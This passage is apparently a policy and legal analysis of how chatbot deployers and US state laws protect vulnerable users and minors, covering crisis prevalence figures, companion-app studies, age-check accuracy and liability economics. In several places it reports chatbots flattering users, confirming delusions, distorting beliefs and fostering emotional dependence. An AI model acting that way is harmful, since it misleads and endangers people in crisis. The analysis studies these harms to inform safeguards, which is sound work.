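The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives the share of users who show certain signs each week. The last column applies those shares to the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
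|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures considerably. The figures are based on signs in text, not diagnoses. Above all, they don't show how much harm ChatGPT caused, since many of these people would have been in crisis anyway. But they do show that such users are common enough for a deployer to plan for. A share of 0.15% is about one user in 670, not much rarer than the blind pedestrians in *Haley*.

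Sharma and colleagues, including two Anthropic researchers, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined vulnerability by the user's situation, such as a mental-health crisis, a major life change or isolation, and had a Claude model rate its severity. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. They also rated whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance by confirming his belief that coworkers were spying on him. The risk of distortion rose with the user's vulnerability.

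In conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs that the distortion had occurred were also more common among more vulnerable users. Emotional attachment to the chatbot and a habit of treating it as an authority were more strongly linked to these signs than vulnerability was. All these links are correlations, and the same model rated both the user's state and the chatbot's replies from the same transcript, so a user's account of a crisis may have influenced how the model rated the replies.

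Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had written about AI. Bergson and colleagues counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users in a week, so the convergence they report between the two estimates means little.

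In 17 of the 28 cases, the patient was in a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use. People in a first episode usually have no earlier diagnosis of psychosis, so a sign-up form that asked about one would miss them. The median age in the 28 cases was 27.5 and the youngest patient was 17, so a rule that protected only children would have done little for this group. In 18 of the cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms the patient already had. This fits the provisional explanation in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to invent facts.

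### Users of role-play companions

Vulnerable users seem to be much more common on companion apps. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of role-play companions and then followed 102 others. They built an imitation of Character.ai, a popular companion service, and had the participants chat with its characters for seven days, then stop for seven. A clustering algorithm grouped the participants by their answers to questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety. It put 57 in a healthy group and 45, or 44%, in three more vulnerable ones.

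Participants' moods generally improved during a day's chats. Over the week of use, depression scores fell in two of the vulnerable groups, but in one of them they rose again after the chats stopped. Deng and colleagues treat this as a warning that short-term relief can hide later deterioration. The evidence for that is thin, because the group that relapsed had only ten people and nobody was assigned to go without a companion for comparison. The reported statistics for the relapse are also inconsistent, since Z = 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which chance could easily explain, rather than the reported 0.040.

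An automated filter, followed by human checks, flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges for content such as violence or harassment, but only 6% to 12% of the vulnerable groups' exchanges. Many of the healthy participants were presumably enjoying violent stories. A companion app that looked for vulnerable users by counting flagged messages would therefore often pick the wrong people.

The gap between 44% here and OpenAI's 0.15% arises partly because the products have different users, but the definitions differ even more. Deng and colleagues counted people with raised questionnaire scores, after excluding anyone with a serious mental-health condition. OpenAI counted people whose messages showed acute signs. A statute that required special care for "vulnerable users" without defining them could cover nearly half of a companion app's customers or fewer than one in a hundred, depending on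 the definition used.

Vulnerable people may also be more exposed because they use chatbots differently. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, lonely people and those anxious about relationships were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans, but they didn't use chatbots more often. Hours of use are therefore a poor way to identify vulnerable users.

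### Vulnerability in old age

Most special protection in AI policy is for children. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that this misses much of the danger. They divide life into six stages and ask which of five risk factors are elevated in each:

- difficulty understanding what the AI system is and how far to trust it
- difficulty stopping
- handing over a skill that the user is still learning or trying to keep
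- authority to make decisions with serious consequences
- a risk that AI will replace human company.

They judge four of the five to be elevated for people aged 65 and over, all except the one about skills. Three are elevated for children aged 8 to 12 and for teenagers, and two for younger children and people aged 18 to 25. For adults aged 26 to 64, only the one about authority to make decisions is elevated.

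The combination of factors in old age is plausible, because someone whose judgement is declining may still control a lifetime's savings, whereas a ten-year-old who believes everything a chatbot tells him can't sign away a house. But the count of factors doesn't show that older people suffer the most harm, because it weights every factor equally and a single factor can be enough to cause severe harm. For example, a finance employee of working age transferred $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. The matrix also groups a healthy 66-year-old with a 90-year-old who has dementia. Williams and Scurrell present it as a set of hypotheses that still need testing.

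They recommend classifying AI aimed at older or impaired people as high-risk by default. That would cover a medication adviser for dementia patients, but also a large-print crossword app. A better use of the matrix would be to extend particular protections. They also propose adding more verification as the user's decision becomes more consequential. This would help both a confused pensioner about to transfer her savings and a tired 40-year-old accountant, without asking either their age.

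### A mixed population

A deployer with some vulnerable users has to decide whether to protect them separately or give all users the same protections. For example, a hypothetical app might have one million users, of whom 2% are vulnerable.

| Users | Number | Serious harms per 100,000 people a year | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 20,000 | 50 | 10.0 |
| Others | 980,000 | 1 | 9.8 |
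| All | 1,000,000 | about 2 | 19.8 |

The vulnerable 2% of users suffer about half of all the harm, so their risk is much higher than the seemingly low average of about 2 in 100,000. The other half falls on users who aren't considered vulnerable, so a search for vulnerable users wouldn't look for them.

Suppose the firm has one million users, 2% of them vulnerable, and a detector that recognises 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 16,000 vulnerable users and misses 4,000, but it also flags 49,000 other people, so three-quarters of its 65,000 flags are wrong. This share is high mainly because vulnerable users are rare, an effect OpenAI explains with the example of a medical test for a rare disease. If only 0.15% of users were vulnerable, about 98% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

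Now suppose that a safeguard halves the risk for anyone who receives it.

| | Flagged users only | Everybody |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 65,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms prevented a year | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| People affected for each harm prevented | 15,000 | 101,000 |

The targeted safeguard is more efficient, but the universal one prevents more than twice as much harm. The right choice depends on the safeguard's cost per user, including nuisance, lost benefit and lost privacy. If each harm counts as a $1 million loss, protecting the flagged users is worth about $65 per user. Extending the safeguard to the other 935,000 would prevent another 5.7 harms, which is worth only about $6 per user. A safeguard that costs less than $6 per user should cover everyone, and one that costs between $6 and $65 should cover only flagged users. A more expensive one would need a better detector to be worthwhile.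 This calculation leaves out the cost of the detector.

Training a model not to confirm a user's delusions probably costs far less than $6 per user, so everyone should get it. A fifteen-minute review by a trained person costs $10 at a wage of $40 an hour, so it makes sense for flagged users but not for all users. The review is still worthwhile if the training has already halved everyone's risk, because halving a flagged user's risk again is worth about $33.

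### Privacy, stigma and paternalism

The $10 figure leaves out what a user loses when a stranger reads her messages. In the example, 49,000 people who aren't vulnerable would have their conversations examined every year. EU law gives health data special protection, and the Court of Justice has extended that protection to sensitive facts that a firm can infer from other data. An app that infers depression from late-night messages may well need explicit consent. Users may also learn to avoid the words that trigger a flag. If that cuts the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the targeted safeguard would prevent 2.2 harms a year instead of 4.2. A universal safeguard would remain as effective as before, because it doesn't depend on what users reveal.

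Stigma comes from treating a temporary situation as a permanent trait. Someone who wrote desperate messages after a divorce in March may be well by October, but a stored flag would still affect how the app treats him, and thieves could steal it along with his transcripts. Flags should therefore expire quickly. Even a brief flag can hurt a user who notices it, for example when romantic characters disappear and she guesses why.

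The paternalism objection is that adults may decide for themselves whether to spend their evenings with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues offer some support for this. They don't regard deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, and users who rated conversations gave higher ratings than usual to those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. But some people who sent messages the AI had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A user's approval at the time is therefore weak evidence that a conversation was good for them.

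The objection is strongest against safeguards that take something away. In the example, a firm that locks flagged users' accounts shuts out three people who aren't vulnerable for each one who is. If it shows them a helpline number instead, those three lose a few seconds. Since most flags are wrong, a flag alone should lead only to mild and reversible measures, and anything stronger should wait until a person has checked the flag.

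Consent removes much of the difficulty of alerting someone about a user at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative whom the company may alert. If its systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. Any notice to the contact is short and contains no transcripts. The user keeps more privacy from the contact than from the company, but he has agreed to this and can leave at any time.

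Voluntary schemes are weak because many people in trouble won't have joined. If one in ten vulnerable users in the example enrolled, and the scheme recognised 80% of them and halved their risk, it would prevent 0.4 harms a year. Relying on users to protect themselves also conflicts with expert opinion about who is responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them revise their ratings after seeing other experts' answers. For nearly all the risks, the experts judged AI users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. The study compared whole groups, so it can't show which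 users need the most help, and many of its risks, such as weapons development, have little to do with companion apps.

### Safeguards that diagnose nobody

Deng and colleagues propose "non-diagnostic safeguards" for companion apps. A new user might choose a reason for coming, such as entertainment or company, and the app could then recommend mentor and supportive friend characters more prominently than riskier ones. This is less intrusive than a psychological profile, but a stored record that someone came because she was lonely is still sensitive. They also suggest using risk indicators to adjust recommendations, which requires the app to infer something about her. The app can reduce the problem by using her answer only for the current session and then deleting it.

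Deployers can base safeguards on the topic of a conversation without assessing the user. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. A deployer could make its chatbot more careful in every conversation about a relationship, for instance by not declaring that a partner is a narcissist based only on the user's account. Someone in a stable marriage would lose very little from that caution.

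Deployers can also study vulnerability before launch. Williams and Scurrell suggest testing systems on simulated users with particular combinations of risk factors, such as a poor understanding of AI together with control over a large sum of money. The companion app's firm could run thousands of simulated conversations without reading any real ones. Simulated users may behave differently from real people in distress, so the firm would still need complaints and incident reports to find problems the tests missed.

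Even with these methods, firms still need to single people out in an emergency. If a user writes that he has the pills in front of him, a cautious tone and a well-tested model may not be enough, and somebody may have to act within minutes. But the firm can respond to that message without first classifying the person who wrote it, and it doesn't need to keep a label on his account afterwards.

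## Chatbot laws that set duties by age, and the problem of knowing who is a child

American states' companion-chatbot laws focus largely on one kind of user vulnerability, being under 18. These laws cover the companion app in Deployment B, which is outside the strict tier of every risk-based scheme. But the app's owner sees only what users type, so each state has to decide what a firm owes a child it hasn't identified as a child.

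### California's first law and its replacement

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, including the returns assistant in Deployment A. For users of all ages, an operator (the statute's word for a deployer) must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing suicidal content and to refer users in crisis to a helpline. It must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human.

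Three further duties apply only to a user "that the operator knows is a minor". The operator must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions. An app that never asks its users' ages may therefore have no duty to remind a 13-year-old to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

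California replaced these three duties with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Under the final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections designed for children.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the first option works. Another California statute requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when somebody sets up an account, and to pass an age bracket to each app that requests it. An operator that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. If there is no signal, as on a website, the operator must reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. The proposed rules allow operators to use face analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement.

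An operator that admits children must then do the following:

- **Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children, and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.
- **Protective defaults.** The chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. A child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and 16- and 17-year-olds have somewhat looser rules on memory.
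- **Crisis protocol.** If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
- **Parental controls.** Parents must be able to adjust the defaults and block access for children under 16. The operator must actively promote these controls.
- **Limits on behaviour.** The operator must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including romantic interest in a child, excessive flattery, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.
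- **Audits.** An independent auditor must check compliance every two years, and before any substantial modification that the risk assessment shows to be more dangerous for children.

| Date | What starts to apply under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age determination, or child protections for everyone |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessment, defaults, crisis protocol, parental controls and limits on behaviour, advertising and data use |
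| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first test of whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audit, or before release for newer chatbots; operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 |

The old duties towards known minors seem to end on 1 January 2027, six months before the new ones begin, because the amendment that deletes the old duties has no delayed effective date. In between, operators would have to determine which users are children but would have few duties towards them under either law.

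Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If 100,000 of the companion app's 2 million users were children, one negligent violation affecting every child could in theory cost the firm $500 million. Children and parents can also sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and the $1,000 minimum doesn't apply.

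### New York's twelve barred features

New York chose prohibitions instead of assessments and audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, whether or not anyone uses it for company. Its twelve "unsafe" features fall into four groups:

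- **Posing as a person:** suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions, or deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
- **Simulating a relationship:** claiming a personal, professional or authority role, expressing personal opinions or emotional appeals, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and any similar feature that the attorney general adds by regulation.
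- **Remembering personal matters:** using information about the user's health, well-being or private life from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.
- **Dangerous content:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and sexually explicit material.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the profits from it, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on that data.

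Some of these prohibitions are very broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a homework helper that tells a pupil "I think your second draft is better" may be expressing a personal opinion. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring and productivity tools. The final law exempts research, efficiency and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general-purpose tutor could still be covered.

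The rule on memory could also make children less safe. If a 15-year-old writes about suicide on Monday and says on Tuesday that she has given away her things, a chatbot that can't use Monday's message may not recognize Tuesday's as a warning sign. California's law avoids this problem because its limit on memory doesn't apply to information needed for the child's safety, but New York's text has no such exception.

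### Colorado, Georgia and the common core

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), chatbot operators must estimate users' ages from 1 January 2027, using "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer rewards for using the chatbot more, and it must take "technically feasible" measures against sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. It must also provide tools for managing privacy and account settings.

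Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents regard such wording as weak. Business groups find the law too uncertain. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that this promise doesn't bind him or define those terms. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026) expect in *HB 26-1263* that the law will need no new staff or money, which is another reason enforcement may be light.

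*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws passed by September 2026, before California and New York added their newer ones. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten impose extra duties towards minors, usually reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Connecticut also prohibits offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

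This common core uses age sensibly. All users get the crisis referral, which costs firms little, and the laws reserve most of the more intrusive safeguards, such as parental controls, for minors. But an adult in crisis gets little beyond the referral and a notice that he is talking to AI.

Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540*, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, operators must check a user's age before opening a feature that may produce sexually explicit content. The method must be commercially reasonable and "proportionate to the risk of the feature", which could mean estimating the user's age, relying on account information or, where necessary, checking identity. Help with algebra requires no check. Neither does a chatbot that plays a romantic partner without explicit content, although Georgia prohibits operators from letting it play that role with a user they should have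 recognised as a minor.

| Law | When the main child protections apply | Duty to check age |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operator knows the user is a minor | None |
| California SB 1119 | Operator determines that the user is a child, or treats everyone as one | Yes, unless everyone gets the protections |
| New York S9051B | Until an accepted method shows that the user is an adult | Yes, before offering any barred feature |
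| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Operator knows the user is a minor | Yes, by estimation |
| Georgia SB 540 | Operator knows or should have known; some also apply if it markets the chatbot to minors | Only for sexually explicit features |

### What each trigger rewards

A law that depends on actual knowledge rewards a firm for not asking users their age. If the firm behind the companion app removes the date of birth from its sign-up form, it knows of fewer minors and so has fewer duties. A competitor that builds software to recognise teenagers takes on costs that the first firm avoids. The rule's main advantage is privacy, because users don't have to prove their age.

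Under a reason-to-know rule, a firm can't ignore evidence it has. A user who writes about her eighth-grade teacher and asks the app to hide their chats from her mother is probably a child, and a court could hold that the firm should have noticed. The rule also covers firms that advertise to teenagers while officially admitting only adults. But it rewards firms for keeping less evidence, such as by deleting transcripts early. It also leaves careful firms unsure how many such remarks give them reason to know that a user is a child, since teachers and parents mention eighth grade too.

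If a law requires operators to check users' ages before offering restricted features, they can't benefit from not knowing who is a child. New York's text does this, even though it defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The operator may offer the barred features only if it has also used an accepted method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor, so an operator that hasn't checked can't offer them to anybody.

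This third kind of rule encourages firms to use the cheapest method the regulator accepts. It may also encourage them to exclude children. Under SB 1119, an operator that bans minors must check ages and publish how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess risks to children, set protective defaults or undergo an audit. A 16-year-old who gets past the check would use a product that nobody had tested for users her age. She would have no claim under SB 1119 for the missing safeguards, although she might under other law.

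California lets operators avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. This suits a homework helper, whose adult users would hardly notice a ban on romance. It suits the companion app poorly, because adults who pay for a companion that remembers them would lose that memory and be limited to two hours a day unless they proved their age. The statute also leaves unclear whether an operator that chooses this option must do the risk assessment and the audit, since the option mentions neither.

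### How often age checks are wrong

The cheapest way to check users' ages is to ask them, but children often lie. Research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an adult age.

California's operating-system signal doesn't fully solve this problem, because it depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device. If a parent entered it, the signal is probably right. But a 15-year-old who set up her own phone may have the same false age in every app, and each operator can treat that age as established. California would then accept a false statement of age made on her phone, though it proposes to reject the same statement made on a website. In Colorado, developers must use a similar signal unless they have reliable evidence that the age is wrong, according to the Colorado General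 Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. This exception is useful for an app with months of transcripts about school that suggest the user is a child.

Software can also estimate age from a photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. On visa photographs, the best program was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. An average error of three years matters little when a shop is checking a 45-year-old, but an error that size could classify a 17-year-old as an adult.

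The table shows the effect this error would have if mistakes followed a bell curve and were equally likely in both directions. The last column uses a threshold of 25 because some services treat everyone who looks younger than that as a possible minor, to miss fewer children.

| True age | Treated as a minor, threshold 18 | Treated as a minor, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 85% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 70% | 99% |
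| 22 | 15% | 78% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

With a threshold of 18, three in ten 16-year-olds pass as adults. Raising it to 25 stops nearly all of them, but most 22-year-olds then have to prove their age another way. Some systems are more accurate. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that in 2025 tests on Australian school students, face scans came within 18 months of the right age in 85% of cases. On the same bell-curve assumption, only about 3% of 16-year-olds would pass at a threshold of 18. Accuracy depends on the image, the software and the people tested, so an operator needs error rates for users like its own.

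None of the American statutes discussed here specifies how many children an age check may miss. New York requires a method that reasonably guards against circumvention, and Colorado requires one that is commercially reasonable. A maximum error rate at particular ages would be more useful, because the average error rate over all adults can be low even when a check fails for 16- and 17-year-olds. Operators could estimate the rate at each age by testing the check on volunteers whose ages they have confirmed.

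Even an accurate age check covers only the person who takes it, so an older brother can scan his face and then hand the phone to a younger sibling. Seyfarth reports that Colorado's August draft rules would require operators to reassess a user's age when new signals suggest that the first estimate was wrong. This would address the problem only if the operator keeps analysing what users write.

### Privacy and free speech

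NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, argues that strict age checks make firms collect more sensitive data about minors. It wants Colorado to accept self-declaration unless a firm wilfully disregards evidence that the declared age is false. Data collected for age checks can be stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained identity-document photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal against a decision about their age. Adults whom a face scan has wrongly classified as minors are the most likely to face this risk.

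Legislators have responded with limits on the data. New York requires operators to delete age information immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions, and to offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Georgia prohibits selling the data or using it for anything but the age check. Colorado's draft would not let operators make an identity document the only method. These rules reduce the damage from a data theft if operators and their contractors obey them. Letting users state their own age protects privacy better, but it can't support duties that depend on age if a third of children lie.

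The free-speech objection to age checks is that adults must identify themselves before they can read or write something lawful. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The majority held that the law burdened adults only incidentally, because a state may keep such material from children and needs some way to tell children from adults. Georgia's required check before sexually explicit features closely resembles the Texas rule. New York's rule goes much further because it requires adults to establish their age before a chatbot may give them its opinion, which children may usually hear lawfully too.

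Rulings on social media, where most content is lawful for children, have been mixed. NetChoice says courts have repeatedly blocked age-verification laws, and cites its own cases in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The following month, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, declined to rule on the age checks in the state's 2024 social media law because they had not yet taken effect. SB 1119 relies on that law when the operating system provides no signal, so a later ruling against the 2024 law could also weaken the chatbot statute.

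The rules on what a chatbot may write face a separate challenge, because American courts rarely uphold laws that regulate speech by its content. NetChoice calls Colorado's rule on emotional dependence "blatantly content-based". CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540 partly because it considered the phrase "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" so vague that it could cover businesses the law shouldn't reach. To support its constitutional objections, it cited a December 2025 ruling from Arkansas and a March 2026 Ninth Circuit decision.

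States can reply that they are regulating how a product behaves. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a family's lawsuit against Character.AI, declined at that stage to hold that it was. Even if courts protect it, specific rules should be easier to defend. NetChoice itself suggests concentrating on output that discourages a minor's real-world relationships, claims exclusivity or penalises the minor for leaving. Georgia already bars some of this, such as feigned loneliness when a minor tries to end a conversation. New York's ban on flattery is much harder to apply, because a judge would have to distinguish flattery from ordinary encouragement.

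### The British alternative

British law bases duties on a service's likely audience, so a firm can owe duties towards children before it has identified any child among its users. The Children's Code, which the data-protection regulator has applied since 2021, covers online services that children are likely to use, even those meant for adults. A firm must either establish users' ages with a certainty appropriate to the risk from its use of their data or apply the code's protections to everyone. The first option resembles Georgia's rule on proportionate checks, and the second resembles California's choice.

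The Online Safety Act 2023 takes a similar approach to harmful content. A service it covers must assess whether children are likely to use it, and needs highly effective age checks before it can conclude that they can't gain access. If a significant number of children use the service, or it is likely to attract them, it must assess the risks to them and protect them, even if it doesn't ask users for their date of birth. The test resembles the reasoning about blind pedestrians in *Haley*.

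But the Act was written for search engines and for services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom said in 2024 that it covers chatbots with these features and chatbots that can produce pornography. A companion app where each user talks privately to one character could therefore fall outside most of the Act, even if many children used it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not to one that uses flattery to keep a 14-year-old talking all night.

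## Whether small firms should owe less

British law bases a service's duties towards children on its likely audience, whatever the firm's size. Many other laws impose lighter duties on small firms, because the same rule can cost them far more relative to their size. It is hard to decide whether Deployment B, the companion app, should get this kind of relief, because the firm has only 12 employees but the app could hurt any of its 2 million users.

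### Which costs are fixed

Some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they hardly depend on how many people use the product. A lawyer needs about as long to write a risk assessment for an app with 10,000 users as for one with 10 million. If the paperwork costs $300,000, that is $30 per user for the smaller app and 3 cents per user for the larger one. The smaller firm may have to raise its prices or give up before it launches, and the established firm then keeps customers it might have lost to a better product.

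Other costs grow with the number of users. In Deployment B, reviewing the messages of users in crisis takes 500 hours a month. At $40 an hour, this costs $20,000 a month, or one cent per user. A rival with 20 million users would need ten times as many hours and also pay one cent per user. So fixed costs give the companion app's owner a good reason to ask for shorter forms, but not for fewer reviews. Reviews become partly a fixed cost if the law requires an answer within an hour, because somebody must then be on duty all night even when no message arrives.

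Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms regulatory tiering. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, model a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to outsiders, where collecting the tax costs both the regulator and the firms money. If compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiered rules may make some people better off than uniform rules would, and no one worse off.

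Suppose, with invented figures, that measuring and taxing one firm's harm costs $20,000. A large firm that does $1 million of harm responds to the tax by preventing $300,000 of it, so the tax is worth collecting. A small firm that does $10,000 of harm prevents only $3,000, much less than the $20,000 cost. Exempting the small firm saves enough to compensate its victims several times over for the extra $3,000 of harm, but they still lose unless somebody pays them.

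The exemption works in this example because the small firm does little harm. This is often true of small workshops, since a workshop needs more workers to produce more goods, which creates more pollution. But a software company can gain a million users without hiring anybody.

### What the AI Act is likely to cost

Estimates of the AI Act's cost vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It estimated that organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated in the same year that the Act could cost a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system up to €400,000.

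Most of this gap comes from the quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must maintain. The Commission's supporting study put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. CEPS, a Brussels research institute that had worked on the study, replied to the critics that only firms without an existing system would pay this. The duty falls on providers, so a shop that uses bought-in recruitment software wouldn't pay it either.

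ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, still uses the higher range. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) cites Commission impact assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, but it doesn't break the figure down. ACT also lobbied for the relief that the EU adopted in 2026. All the 2021 estimates predate the final Act and its amendments. They support the claim that a small provider without existing procedures faces a heavy fixed cost, but they are poor evidence that small deployers do. Even the Commission's figure for oversight is hard to apply to a shop that ranks 30 job applicants a year, because €5,000 would be more than €160 per applicant.

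### A firm with too little to lose

A user who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice is hurt just as badly if the firm behind it is small, and may be less likely to get compensation. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this also affects how careful firms are to prevent harm. A firm with $30,000 in assets treats an accident with $100,000 in liability exactly like one with $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases.

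Suppose the companion app's owner has assets of $1 million, and the app has a 2% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth its cost to society, since it prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year, but the firm itself would benefit much less.

| Whose point of view | Calculation | Most that the safeguard is worth a year |
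|---|---|---|
| Society | 1% × $20 million | $200,000 |
| The firm, under strict liability | 1% × $1 million | $10,000 |
| The firm, under negligence | 2% × $1 million | $20,000 |

Under strict liability, the safeguard only halves the firm's expected payment. Under negligence, it removes the payment entirely, because the firm has then taken reasonable care. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence. In the example, the firm would buy the safeguard if its assets exceeded $5 million under negligence, or $10 million under strict liability. With $1 million, it wouldn't buy the safeguard under either rule.

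Shavell's comparison of the two rules assumes care takes effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to his article, finds that if care costs money, firms take more care under strict liability. Most AI safeguards cost money, so Shavell's work doesn't settle which rule suits them better.

A firm with few assets may also launch products that do more harm than good. Without the safeguard, the app causes $400,000 of expected harm a year, but its owner expects to pay only $20,000 of that. If the app is worth $150,000 a year to its owner and users together, before counting the harm, the firm will launch it even though society loses $250,000 a year.

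The example exaggerates the problem for some start-ups. If investors value a company at $50 million, its founders have more to lose than the $1 million in its bank account. But owners can reduce what they could lose by paying out profits or putting a risky product in a separate company with almost no assets. A large business could set up such a company, which might then qualify for an exemption meant for small firms. EU rules limit this tactic by counting the staff and turnover of linked companies towards a firm's size.

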